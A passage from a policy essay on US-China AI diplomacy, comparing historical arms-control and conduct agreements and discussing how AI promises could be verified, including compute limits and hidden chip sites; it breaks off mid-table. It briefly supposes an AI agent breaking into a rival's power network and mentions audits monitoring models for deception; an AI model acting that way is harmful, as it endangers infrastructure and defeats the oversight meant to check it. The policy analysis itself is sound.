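The first official AI talks, in May 2024, are the closest thing to a test of whether China wants this bargain. According to Singer, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that the Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until the controls were lifted.

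The two governments' statements at the time fit the milder account better. The White House said the delegations had exchanged views on AI safety and managing risk, and China's Foreign Ministry said its side had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. Both could have been hiding a worse meeting. But the United States kept its restrictions, and six months later, in Lima, Xi still affirmed human control over nuclear weapons. China evidently didn't need chips in return for a promise that required so little of it, though it might well need them in return for accepting an inspection.

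Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who runs the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, writes instead in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that the Geneva talks produced nothing "because there was no leverage". But the United States had restricted chip sales since 2022 and China badly wanted relief, so the United States did have leverage and chose not to trade it.

Beall wouldn't relax export controls in exchange for cooperation either. He met Communist Party advisers and laboratory directors in China before the May 2026 summit, and found that their complaints always came in the same order: export controls, limits on renting computing power, and blacklists of Chinese companies. Yet he would tighten the controls while coordinating narrowly on weaponised and runaway AI. China's only reward for cooperating would be its own safety. That may be enough, but the plan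 is closer to keeping safety cooperation separate from the competition than to bargaining for restraint.

### Eight channels in August 2022

Linkage can also destroy cooperation that already exists. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2–3 August 2022. On 5 August, China's Foreign Ministry cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States and suspended five other kinds of cooperation.

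| Channel | What China did | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | Suspended | Leaders agreed to resume in November 2022 |
| Cooperation against illegal drugs | Suspended | Leaders agreed in November 2023; a working group met in January 2024 |
| Defence policy talks | Cancelled | January 2024 |
| Military talks on safety at sea | Cancelled | April 2024 |
| Return of illegal migrants | Suspended | By June 2024, with a large charter flight |
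| Talks between theatre commanders | Cancelled | September 2024 |
| Legal assistance in criminal cases | Suspended | No clear date |
| Cooperation against cross-border crime | Suspended | No clear date, apart from the work on drugs |

None of these channels had caused the quarrel. The talks on safety at sea exist to prevent accidents between ships and aircraft, and they stopped just as China began large military exercises around Taiwan. They resumed after 20 months, and the theatre commanders didn't speak for 25 months. An AI incident channel would be an obvious candidate for suspension too, because cutting it off would alarm the other side and, on an ordinary day, do little harm to the state that cut it off.

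The drug talks show how a state can suspend cooperation on one issue and then trade its return for a concession on another. When the leaders agreed to resume the talks in November 2023, the US Commerce Department removed a Chinese police forensic institute from its export blacklist. China had described the listing as an obstacle to cooperation. China later tightened its controls on three chemicals used to make fentanyl. The export concession therefore helped secure useful cooperation, but some of it was cooperation that China had itself suspended. A government that wins concessions for ending a suspension has more reason to suspend cooperation again.

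### When to link and when not to

Linking issues can make each promise stronger. *Linkage Politics* (Lohmann 1997) models what happens when cheating in one area brings punishment in another. Suppose a state would gain 3 and lose 2 in future benefits by cheating on inspections, and would gain 1 and lose 4 by cheating on a chip agreement. If the agreements are separate, it cheats on inspections. If cheating on either agreement ends both, the state would lose 6 and gain at most 4, so it keeps both.

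Linking safety talks to other issues also means that a quarrel over one of those issues can end the talks. Suppose the talks have a 5% chance of collapsing each year on their own, and a government then ties them to trade, chips and Taiwan, each with a separate 10% annual chance of a quarrel serious enough to end them. The chance that the talks survive a year falls from 95% to about 69%, and the chance that they survive three years falls from 86% to 33%.

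That risk is worth taking to get restraint that a state wouldn't otherwise offer, such as a limit on training or the inspection of data centres. Chips are the natural thing to trade in return, since a limit on training would probably involve counting them anyway, and the United States could supply them in stages as inspectors confirmed that China was complying. Adding soybeans or Taiwan to the deal would bring in disputes that have nothing to do with AI.

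Linkage offers almost nothing for a hotline, a shared definition of an incident or human control of nuclear launch. Both countries already gain from these, so neither needs a concession in return, and linking them to other issues would only give each country something to suspend in a dispute. Bill Bishop, in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, suggests putting Bessent and the vice premier He Lifeng in charge of a permanent AI dialogue, to give it political weight and connect it to the wider relationship. They would be well placed to negotiate a trade of chips for pacing. The incident channel would be safer with officials who don't negotiate tariffs, and with a written promise from both governments to keep it open during disputes over other issues.

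## What earlier agreements between rivals did to competition outside their terms

Rival powers promised each other restraint long before AI, and in several cases researchers can count what they built, tested or stole afterwards. The most famous agreements limited weapons. Some less famous ones covered how armed forces behave when they meet or how safely a rival keeps its arsenal, and these are closer to what the United States and China have promised about AI.

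### Cruisers after the Washington treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 stopped a race in battleships among Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. The lecture *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* says the US Navy's senior advisers had wanted the American and British battle fleets to grow to 1,000,000 tons each. The treaty held each of those fleets to 525,000 tons, just over half that, and Japan's to 315,000. It also banned almost all new battleships for ten years.

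The Washington Naval Treaty restricted smaller warships much less than battleships and aircraft carriers. Article XI, in the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, limited other warships to 10,000 tons, and Article XII limited their guns to 8 inches. But as Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes, a country could build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as it liked.

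All five navies then built cruisers up to the limit. None had a modern cruiser of that size with 8-inch guns in 1922. By the end of 1929, Britain and its dominions had built or started 15, Japan 12 and the United States eight, and Congress had authorised 15 more. The Naval Historical Center's *U.S. Navy Active Ship Force Levels, 1917-1923* lists 18 battleships and 13 cruisers in the US Navy in 1923. The US Navy had 17 battleships and 37 cruisers when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941.

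Many of those cruisers would have been built without the treaty, so they are not all evidence of substitution. Congress had approved ten of the 37 in 1916, and Japan was already working on a heavy cruiser design when the conference met. According to a history reposted by Weapons and Warfare, Britain's target of 70 cruisers came from Admiral John Jellicoe's tour of the empire in 1919–20. The treaty freed money for cruisers by stopping battleship construction, but its clearest effect was on the kind of cruiser each navy built. The 10,000-ton ceiling became the standard size because no admiral wanted a ship smaller than the enemy's.

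The treaty's limits on battleships, then the most valued weapon, also pushed money towards aircraft carriers, which later replaced them. The treaty limited ordinary carriers to 27,000 tons, but it let each country convert two unfinished battleship or battlecruiser hulls into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. A U.S. Navy history calls the resulting conversions "a perhaps unintended consequence". With two of them, the Lexington and the Saratoga, the navy learned how to use the kind of ship that would decide the Pacific war.

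Limits also spread to more types of ship, partly because of the cruisers. According to Weapons and Warfare, Britain could not afford enough of the large new cruisers, so it sought lower limits at Geneva in 1927 and in London in 1930. The Geneva talks failed, but the London treaty capped heavy cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. It also limited destroyers to 150,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 105,500 tons for Japan, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*. Japan had begun a carrier designed to stay under 10,000 tons, a size the Washington treaty did not count as a carrier. The London text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* sets rules for carriers of that size too.

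The first treaty moved the competition into cruisers, and their cost helped produce a second treaty. Haas expected something similar in Europe, where a gap in one agreement would create pressure for the next. But France and Italy stayed out of the new cruiser limits, and Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936.

### Underground tests and extra warheads

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests as long as their debris stayed inside the testing country's borders. By the Arms Control Association's count, the United States had carried out about 85 underground tests by the end of 1962 and carried out about 730 more before it stopped testing in 1992. The Soviet Union had carried out two by the end of 1962 and later carried out 494 more.

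Those totals make the treaty look like a licence to test, but testing as a whole changed much less:

| Average tests per year, of all kinds | 1955–1962 | 1964–1970 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 31 | 45 |
| Soviet Union | 25 | 16 |
| Together | 57 | 61 |

The earlier period includes a moratorium of almost three years. Excluding 1959 and 1960, when neither country tested, the averages were 42 for the United States and 34 for the Soviet Union, so combined testing fell after the treaty. With or without those years, American tests moved underground but were no less frequent, while Soviet tests became less frequent, perhaps because testing underground was harder. Both countries were still designing new warheads and would certainly have continued to test them. The treaty did stop most of the fallout, which was what the public had worried about.

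There is also direct evidence that the treaty increased underground testing. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff would support the treaty only if the government promised the laboratories a large and continuing underground testing programme. President John F. Kennedy agreed because he needed the Chiefs' support to get the treaty through the Senate.

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, a five-year freeze on missile launchers. Melvin Laird, the US defence secretary, told Congress that he could not support it unless Congress also funded a new missile submarine and a new bomber. The president got his own military's consent to the freeze by giving it other weapons. Models of arms races tend to leave out such bargains because they treat each state as one player.

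SALT I left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile. The Pentagon counted about 5,700 American strategic warheads and bombs in 1972 and 9,200 at the start of 1979. Its figure for the Soviet Union doubled from about 2,500 to 5,000. The number of American land-based missile launchers stayed at 1,054 throughout.

Most of the American increase was under way before the freeze. The United States had put its first missiles with several independently aimed warheads into service in 1970, two years earlier, and had already planned the rest of the conversion. The Soviet Union first flight-tested such missiles in 1973, but must have been developing them for years. This timing makes it hard to accept the strong version of the Wilson Center history's claim that SALT I spurred the arms race. The freeze probably made extra warheads more attractive, since neither side could add launchers, but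 it didn't create the programmes.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed the same day, gives better evidence that restraint failed to spread. The main public argument for putting multiple warheads on each missile was that they would overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The treaty almost banned those defences, but the United States kept adding warheads because the programme already had a budget and political supporters.

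Later treaties did limit warheads. In 1974 the two leaders agreed in principle to limit how many missiles could carry more than one warhead, and SALT II of 1979 also capped the number of warheads on each missile type. The Senate never ratified SALT II, although both governments mostly observed it for several years. The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. SALT I probably helped bring START about, because its negotiators had already settled how each side would count launchers from satellites and where to take complaints. But START came 19 years later, after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy on almost everything, so nobody can say how much SALT I contributed. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* lists agreements on conventional forces, chemical weapons and confidence-building from the same few years, which suggests that the end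 of the Cold War was the main cause of START.

After the test ban, further limits on nuclear testing came more slowly and were weaker. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Most countries signed a complete ban in 1996, but it has still not entered into force.

### A ban that the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned the development, production and possession of biological weapons. It allowed research for protection or other peaceful purposes and provided for no inspections. The United States had already renounced such weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed, and within about two years set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that hid a large part of a much-expanded weapons programme. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, who defected in 1992, estimated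 that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. There is no good figure for its size in 1972. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

The Soviet Union expanded exactly what the Biological Weapons Convention prohibited, so the expansion isn't spillover, although people sometimes cite it as proof that arms control encourages an arms race. The convention allowed peaceful research, which gave the programme a cover story but wasn't the reason for expanding it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, 2012) traces the expansion to scientists who persuaded the Soviet leadership that the country was falling behind in molecular biology. Soviet officials also seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating.

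That assumption is the most relevant part of this history for AI. The United States gave up a whole class of weapons without asking for anything in return, about as strong a signal as one could design, and many of the people it should have reassured did not believe it. The historian Raymond Garthoff has suggested that earlier American disinformation, meant to lead Soviet scientists into fruitless research, helped convince them that a secret American programme existed. If so, disinformation from one part of the US government made another part's later renunciation harder to believe.

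The convention still had one restraining effect beyond its terms. Article IX committed members to negotiate a ban on chemical weapons. They concluded one 21 years later, in 1993, and unlike the convention, it included inspections.

### Ships that agreed not to collide

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 resembles the US-China incident channel more closely than any of these treaties does. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other around the world and regularly cut across each other's paths, in what Admiral Elmo Zumwalt called a "running game of chicken". Soviet destroyers hit the USS Walker on two successive days in May 1967, after which Gerald Ford, then a leader in Congress, suggested letting the navy open fire. The United States proposed talks instead, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970.

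The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals, and not practise attacks on the other side's ships or shine lights at their bridges. Complaints went through naval attachés, and the two navies met every year to review incidents. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the agreement did not directly affect the size, weaponry or structure of either fleet. It also did not restrict spying. The Soviet side wanted ships and aircraft to stay a fixed distance apart, but the United States refused, partly because this would have hampered its intelligence collection.

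The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union worked as intended. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. These figures are probably rough. In *Incidents at Sea*, a review of a later book by the naval historian David Winkler, Bogart says that Winkler lists just over 300 reportable incidents since 1972. At 40 a year, the total would have passed that number in eight years, so the two counts must use different definitions. But there is little doubt that incidents fell. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, and Pedrozo records no serious incident between them.

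Better relations might have produced the same calm without an agreement, since both countries wanted détente in 1972. The 1980s are a better test because détente had ended by then. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships interfered with the American search for the wreckage. They stopped after a warning about their obligations, and at the next annual meeting the Soviet navy made a special effort to repair the damage, according to an American admiral whom Winkler interviewed. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

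Lehman praised the agreement while building a 600-ship fleet to prepare for war with the other party to it, and he evidently saw no conflict between the two. The US Navy had about 650 ships in 1972 and was shrinking as it retired vessels from the Second World War. According to Defense Department figures in Maritime Reporter (1989), it had 479 in 1980 and 565 in 1988.

At first sight, the Soviet navy seems to offer stronger evidence that the agreement intensified competition outside its terms. Mary Glantz's study of Soviet military journals, in Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), found that the main journal printed 37 articles on purely naval subjects in the eight years or so from 1972, compared with 33 in the previous fourteen. She dates the Soviet effort to build a surface fleet that could challenge the Americans worldwide to 1972, the year of the agreement.

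But the timing of the Soviet naval buildup is misleading. Glantz attributes the buildup to the American failure in Vietnam, which made the US armed forces look weak. The Soviet Union had started building its first proper aircraft carrier in 1970, and by Pedrozo's count it already had 25 cruisers to the Americans' nine. Not every part of the fleet was growing, either. In *Soviet Naval Shipbuilding Programs* (1973), the CIA judged that Soviet planners had accepted some reduction in numbers in return for more capable surface ships.

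If anything, the build-up helped cause the agreement. Winkler, in the same collection, tells of a Soviet captain who took an American delegate aside during the negotiations and explained that the fleet had grown so fast that the navy had given its new missile ships to officers in their early thirties and was worried about how they handled them. "Hence, we decided to invite you here to implement some controls." A state that is racing hard may need safety rules more than one that isn't, so an agreement and an acceleration can easily occur together without the agreement having caused the acceleration.

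The agreement could plausibly have intensified competition by helping the Soviet navy get more money. It gave the navy a direct relationship with its American counterpart that no other Soviet service had, and navies compete with their own countries' armies for funding. Pedrozo opposed a similar agreement with China partly because the prestige might win the Chinese navy a larger share of military spending. There doesn't seem to be any evidence that the Soviet navy gained funding this way.

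Restraint spread considerably, but only to similar kinds of conduct. Within a year the two countries extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships. Eleven other states, including Britain and Japan, later made similar agreements with Russia, and a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities applied the approach beyond the high seas. No one has shown that these agreements led either country to cancel a planned ship.

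### The same rules with China

The agreement with China worked less well. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, the maritime safety agreement that the United States and China signed in 1998 adopted many provisions of the 1972 U.S.-Soviet agreement but left out the special signals. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, describe it as vaguer than the Soviet agreement. In 2001, a Chinese fighter hit an American reconnaissance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, China held the American crew for eleven days, and the two militaries cut off contacts for more than a year.

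Redden and Saunders argue that the rules were adequate but that China deliberately took risks to make American surveillance near its coast more dangerous. The Soviet Union had come to want safe encounters because it feared escalation, ran similar surveillance itself and was seeking better relations. China had less to gain from safe encounters because it had few ships spying off California. So a conduct rule may fail when one side finds the danger useful. The American lead in AI could put China in a similar position if Chinese leaders came to see American fear of accidents as leverage.

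The Chinese case also shows how a state under an agreement about conduct could substitute actors the agreement doesn't cover. Pedrozo reports that between 2005 and 2009 most of the harassment of American ships came from fisheries and oceanographic agencies, and that civilian trawlers joined in. A promise between navies would not have covered them. AI has even more such actors, and a promise about what armed forces do with AI does not bind contractors, companies or hackers who work for the government on the side.

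### Locks and guards for a rival's arsenal

American help with other countries' nuclear safety is the closest precedent for joint work on AI safety. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American decisions about whether to share safety and security technology with other nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding argues that what states can share depends partly on how complex the technology is. An official can explain the idea behind a simple coded lock in a speech, but sharing a more complex system takes experts who already know and trust each other, because they have to pass on the know-how by working together.

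In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, publicly described the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, partly so that Soviet officials would hear of them. This was safe because the locks didn't make anyone's bombs more powerful. Ding set out to explain why governments share such technology, so evidence of its effect on the arms race has to come from elsewhere, and there is little sign of an effect. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the Soviet stockpile grew from about 3,300 warheads in 1962 to more than 11,000 in 1970, but the Soviet leadership was determined to catch up after the Cuban missile crisis, regardless of the locks.

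Risk compensation is a little more plausible on the American side. The locks addressed Congress's worry that allied soldiers in Europe could fire American weapons without permission, and the number of American weapons there kept rising, to a peak of about 7,300 in 1971. If Congress had stayed worried, it might have insisted on fewer. But the United States was already sending large numbers of weapons to Europe before the locks existed, so the locks explain at most part of the increase.

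China got less of this help. In Ding's account, the United States did not share weapon locks with China in the 1990s, when the two countries' nuclear scientists had only begun to work together. Accusations of Chinese nuclear spying ended the laboratories' exchange programme at the end of the decade. The refusal to share weapon locks did not extend to all nuclear cooperation. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), by a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describes cooperation on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil safety and security that followed the opening of relations in the 1970s, with China "eager to learn". *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that worked with Chinese experts between 2014 and 2020 on keeping nuclear and radioactive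 material from terrorists.

In 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. China had about 260 nuclear warheads then and about 600 by 2025. Training guards at the centre did not prevent this increase and is very unlikely to have caused it. Competition had more effect on the cooperation than the reverse. NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that still brings the two sides' experts together at the centre, says that strategic competition has "derailed official engagement" on nuclear security. Friendships between technical experts survived the break, which supports Ding's emphasis on them, but they did not keep the governments talking.

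### The promise not to steal trade secrets

Only one well-known promise between the United States and China was about commercial competition. In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property and give its companies an advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, including hacking for military and political secrets.

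Nine months later, the agreement appeared to be working. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that breaches by groups based in China had fallen 90% in two years. The figure came from the American security company FireEye, whose *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed 262 successful intrusions by 72 suspected Chinese groups since early 2013. Of these intrusions, 182 hit networks in the United States. SC Media's *China cyber incursions drop, but more focused, report* put the monthly count at more than 60 in 2013 and fewer than five in early 2016.

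FireEye itself did not give the promise much credit. The decline had begun in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. There was another drop just before Xi's visit, but FireEye suspected that this was to avoid embarrassment during the trip. It offered three other explanations:

- Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which left officers less free to hack for private gain.
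- Security companies had exposed Chinese units by name in 2013.
- The United States had indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014 and was threatening sanctions.

Kevin Mandia, who had just become FireEye's chief executive, stressed the exposure and the indictments, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. He may not have been a neutral judge, since his own firm had done the exposing. If the threat of sanctions explains both the fall and the promise, China may have used the promise to announce a change it had already begun to make under pressure.

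The count also includes both prohibited theft and permitted spying. FireEye said it often could not tell them apart, because navigation software, for example, is useful to both a company and an army. At least 13 groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan in the months after the promise. Others sent malicious emails to targets in Taiwan, Vietnam, Mongolia and elsewhere around China. Because there are no separate figures for the years before, these attacks do not show that hackers moved from stealing designs to stealing state secrets. Some of the apparent decline could also be due to hackers getting better at hiding.

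Chinese companies also had legal ways to get foreign technology, such as buying the firms that owned it. The Rhodium Group estimates that Chinese investment in the United States rose from about $15 billion in 2015 to $46 billion in 2016. This increase is weak evidence of substitution, because much of the money went into sectors such as hotels and entertainment, and investment collapsed over the next two years when both governments tightened their rules.

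American officials later concluded that the theft had resumed. In 2018 the US Trade Representative reported, after investigating Chinese technology policy, that the theft was continuing. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December the Justice Department charged two men with working for Chinese intelligence in a campaign that had stolen data from more than 45 American technology companies and government agencies. China denied the accusations. Part of the campaign dated back to 2014, so the hackers may never have stopped. The trade war had begun by 2018, which gave American officials more reason to publicise Chinese theft and Chinese officials less reason to prevent it.

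The promise lasted longer than the change in behaviour. Britain obtained a similar pledge from China within a month, and the G20 adopted the same rule in November 2015. Twenty governments had agreed to the rule on paper within about eight weeks, but it's hard to point to a company that was safer three years later as a result.

### How much the cases can prove

| Agreement | What it left free | What happened there | How much was probably due to the agreement | Restraint that followed |
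|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Number of cruisers | US cruisers rose from 13 (1923) to 37 (1941) | Some; more for their size than their number | London treaty, 1930; collapsed in 1936 |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Underground tests | US tests rose from 31 to 45 a year; Soviet tests fell from 25 to 16 | Most of the move underground; little of the total | Limit on test size, 1974 |
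| SALT I, 1972 | Warheads per missile | US warheads rose about 60% by 1979; Soviet warheads doubled | Some; the main programmes came first | SALT II, 1979; START, 1991 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Peaceful research | It became cover for a banned Soviet programme | Little | Chemical weapons ban, 1993 |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Fleets and spying | US fleet shrank, then grew 18% between 1980 and 1988 | Almost none | Civilian ships, 1973; copies by eleven states |
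| Nuclear locks, from 1962 | Size of arsenals | Soviet stockpile more than tripled by 1970 | Almost none | More technical help in the 1990s |
| Obama-Xi hacking promise, 2015 | Ordinary espionage | It continued; no reliable count | Unknown | G20 rule, 2015; theft resumed |

Agreements that limited weapons shifted some competition into areas they didn't limit, though usually less than it appears from the raw numbers. Agreements about safety and conduct hardly affected what the rivals built. This fits the theory of substitution, because a navy that stops buzzing enemy ships doesn't free up resources to build more of its own. Restraint also seems to spread fastest where rivals give up least. They extended the rule against mock attacks to civilian ships in a year, but took 19 years to go from freezing launchers to cutting warheads.

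This pattern comes from seven cases, though, and historians remember most of them because something dramatic followed. SALT I would be cited less often if warhead numbers had stayed level. The cases also aren't independent, since three of them date from April and May 1972, when the same two governments were pursuing détente. Those three are closer to one observation than to three. Every case is also an agreement that states were willing to sign, as the selection argument would predict.

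Three cases are too few to show much about how often safety agreements make things worse, even if they had been chosen at random. If such agreements intensified military competition 63% of the time, three random ones would still all turn out harmless about one time in twenty. Finding no clear harm in the sea, lock and hacking cases therefore can't rule out a rate that high. The cases can refute claims that restraint always or never spreads, since they show that it sometimes does and that a safety agreement can work for decades alongside an arms race.

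A fairer test would start from a list of agreements instead of famous outcomes. The Moscow summit of May 1972 would be a good place to begin. The United States and the Soviet Union signed nearly a dozen agreements there, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, including SALT I and the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Others covered medicine, the environment and space, and hardly anyone has studied how those affected the competition.

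## What can be verified, and what verification reveals

The SALT I missile freeze of 1972 needed no inspectors, because each side could count the other's silos by satellite. Many of the promises the United States and China might make about AI concern software, which can't be observed by satellite. Verification, or checking that a commitment is being kept, would often require a state to let its rival's experts into buildings, files or command systems. A state may refuse to make a promise if verification would expose its secrets, but its rival has little reason to slow down because of a promise it can't check.

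### How inspections can make an agreement impossible

A state could prove its honesty by admitting inspectors, so fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why rivals rarely limit their weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states often refuse inspections because inspectors would see more than they need to check compliance.

In one model of arms control, one state may arm in secret and another may respond by arming or going to war. An agreement has to be open enough that a state wouldn't gain by cheating, but it can't reveal so much useful military information that the inspecting state would rather exploit it than keep the agreement. If no level of openness meets both conditions, the states don't reach an agreement.

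Suppose a state gains 4 by cheating undetected and loses 6 if caught. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 40%. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 5 to the inspecting state, and that every 10 percentage points of detection reveal secrets it could exploit for a gain of 1. The inspecting state then gains more from keeping the agreement than from exploiting the secrets until the chance of detection reaches 50%, so a level between 40% and 50% deters both cheating and exploitation. If every 10 points reveal secrets worth 2, that limit falls to 25%, which is below the 40% needed to deter cheating, so no level of inspection deters both.

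After the 1991 Gulf War, inspections that could verify Iraq's disarmament also threatened Saddam Hussein's security. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The agency that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam, and his palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work. Inspecting either would have revealed how to get past his guards while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide.

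American and Soviet negotiators worked around a similar problem in the 1980s. The United States first proposed inspecting missile sites anywhere and at any time, but then decided it couldn't accept such inspections at its own sites. It later proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. This helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

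Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this doesn't show that fear of inspections caused that much spending. Their model implies that rivals would always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, since even a state that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through a deal. But a leader who expects to win outright may see no reason to negotiate.

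### Telling a weapon from a product

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why this conflict between openness and security is worse for some technologies. If military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely. If armed forces and companies use the technology for many purposes, each inspection can reveal more unrelated secrets. They sort 24 technologies by these two properties:

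| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from about 1970: satellites could check the limits | Warships: states relied on intelligence |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, later satellites: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that have many uses and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Talks on anti-satellite weapons, which fall in this zone, failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Americans denied that it was one but struggled to prove it, and they feared that inspections would expose their military satellites.

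They also put AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control its military uses to fail. But only five of their technologies fall there, so the pattern rests on few cases. "AI" also covers both code and data centres full of chips, which are not equally hard to inspect.

### Reporting incidents

To check that a state reports every serious AI incident, an inspector would have to see the internal accident records of that state's companies and armed forces, and know that the records were complete. But some incidents leave evidence in the rival's country. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese engineers could compare the American explanation with their own logs.

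An accident inside a laboratory would leave the other government with no evidence to compare, so it would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews or spies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes these as the most readily available ways of checking AI agreements. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

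An honest report can reveal what a model can do and which network it got into, so a government might delay reporting until engineers have fixed the flaw. A reporting channel can be useful even if states don't report everything, because a state whose software has just hit a rival's infrastructure has its own reasons to explain quickly.

### Testing before release

An inspector checking a promise to test models before release would need to confirm that the company tested the same model it released, that the testers tried hard to bring out its dangerous abilities, and that the company wasn't already using an untested model internally. If anyone can download the model, a rival can repeat the tests, but only after the release. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, outsiders see only its answers and can't be sure which version produced them.

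Baker and colleagues think that security features in AI chips could eventually record which model ran and let states confirm test results confidentially. But they expect that cheats could bypass these features until researchers make substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that inspectors can already visit data centres but can't watch them continuously. The most demanding kind of AI audit, which adds destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, isn't yet feasible.

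Until such methods exist, a thorough check could expose the model, its training data and its code. Anyone who copied the model could use it without paying to train it. Bessent's proposal that the two countries compare ways of testing models is much less risky, because neither side would have to prove that it uses those tests.

### Human involvement in military decisions

An army could easily show inspectors an officer pressing a button to approve a strike. To confirm that the officer made a real decision, the inspectors would have to see the software that links sensors, commanders and weapons, what it showed the officer and how long the officer had to decide. They would also need to rule out a hidden wartime setting that skips the officer's approval. Current methods can't do this, and an army would be unlikely to allow such an inspection, because the software would also reveal its likely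 targets, reaction times and the weak points of its command system.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage behaviour rather than capabilities. This helps only to a limited extent here, because satellites can detect a missile launch but can't show whether a person or a program ordered it. The Shenzhen understanding also leaves "major" undefined, so an inspector wouldn't know which decisions to check. For now, each country has to rely on the other's reluctance to let software start a war.

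### Limits on training compute

To enforce a limit on the computing power used to train AI models, inspectors have to check what known chips are doing, track new chips from the factory, and find any that a state has hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats hidden chips as the hardest problem.

If inspectors can't tell what a known data centre is doing, they can have it switched off. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. China's own chip factories would have to accept tracking too.

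Satellites can usually find a data centre with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A centre of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for its building. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller centres. But if a state conceals its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

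They also use a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. That would be enough for roughly 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit. Four proposals for international agreements would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 calculations. The table shows roughly how long a hidden site would take to reach such limits, if each chip averaged 4 × 10^14 calculations a second, or about 40% of an H100's usual maximum:

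| Hidden chips | 10^24 calculations | 10^25 calculations | 10^27 calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
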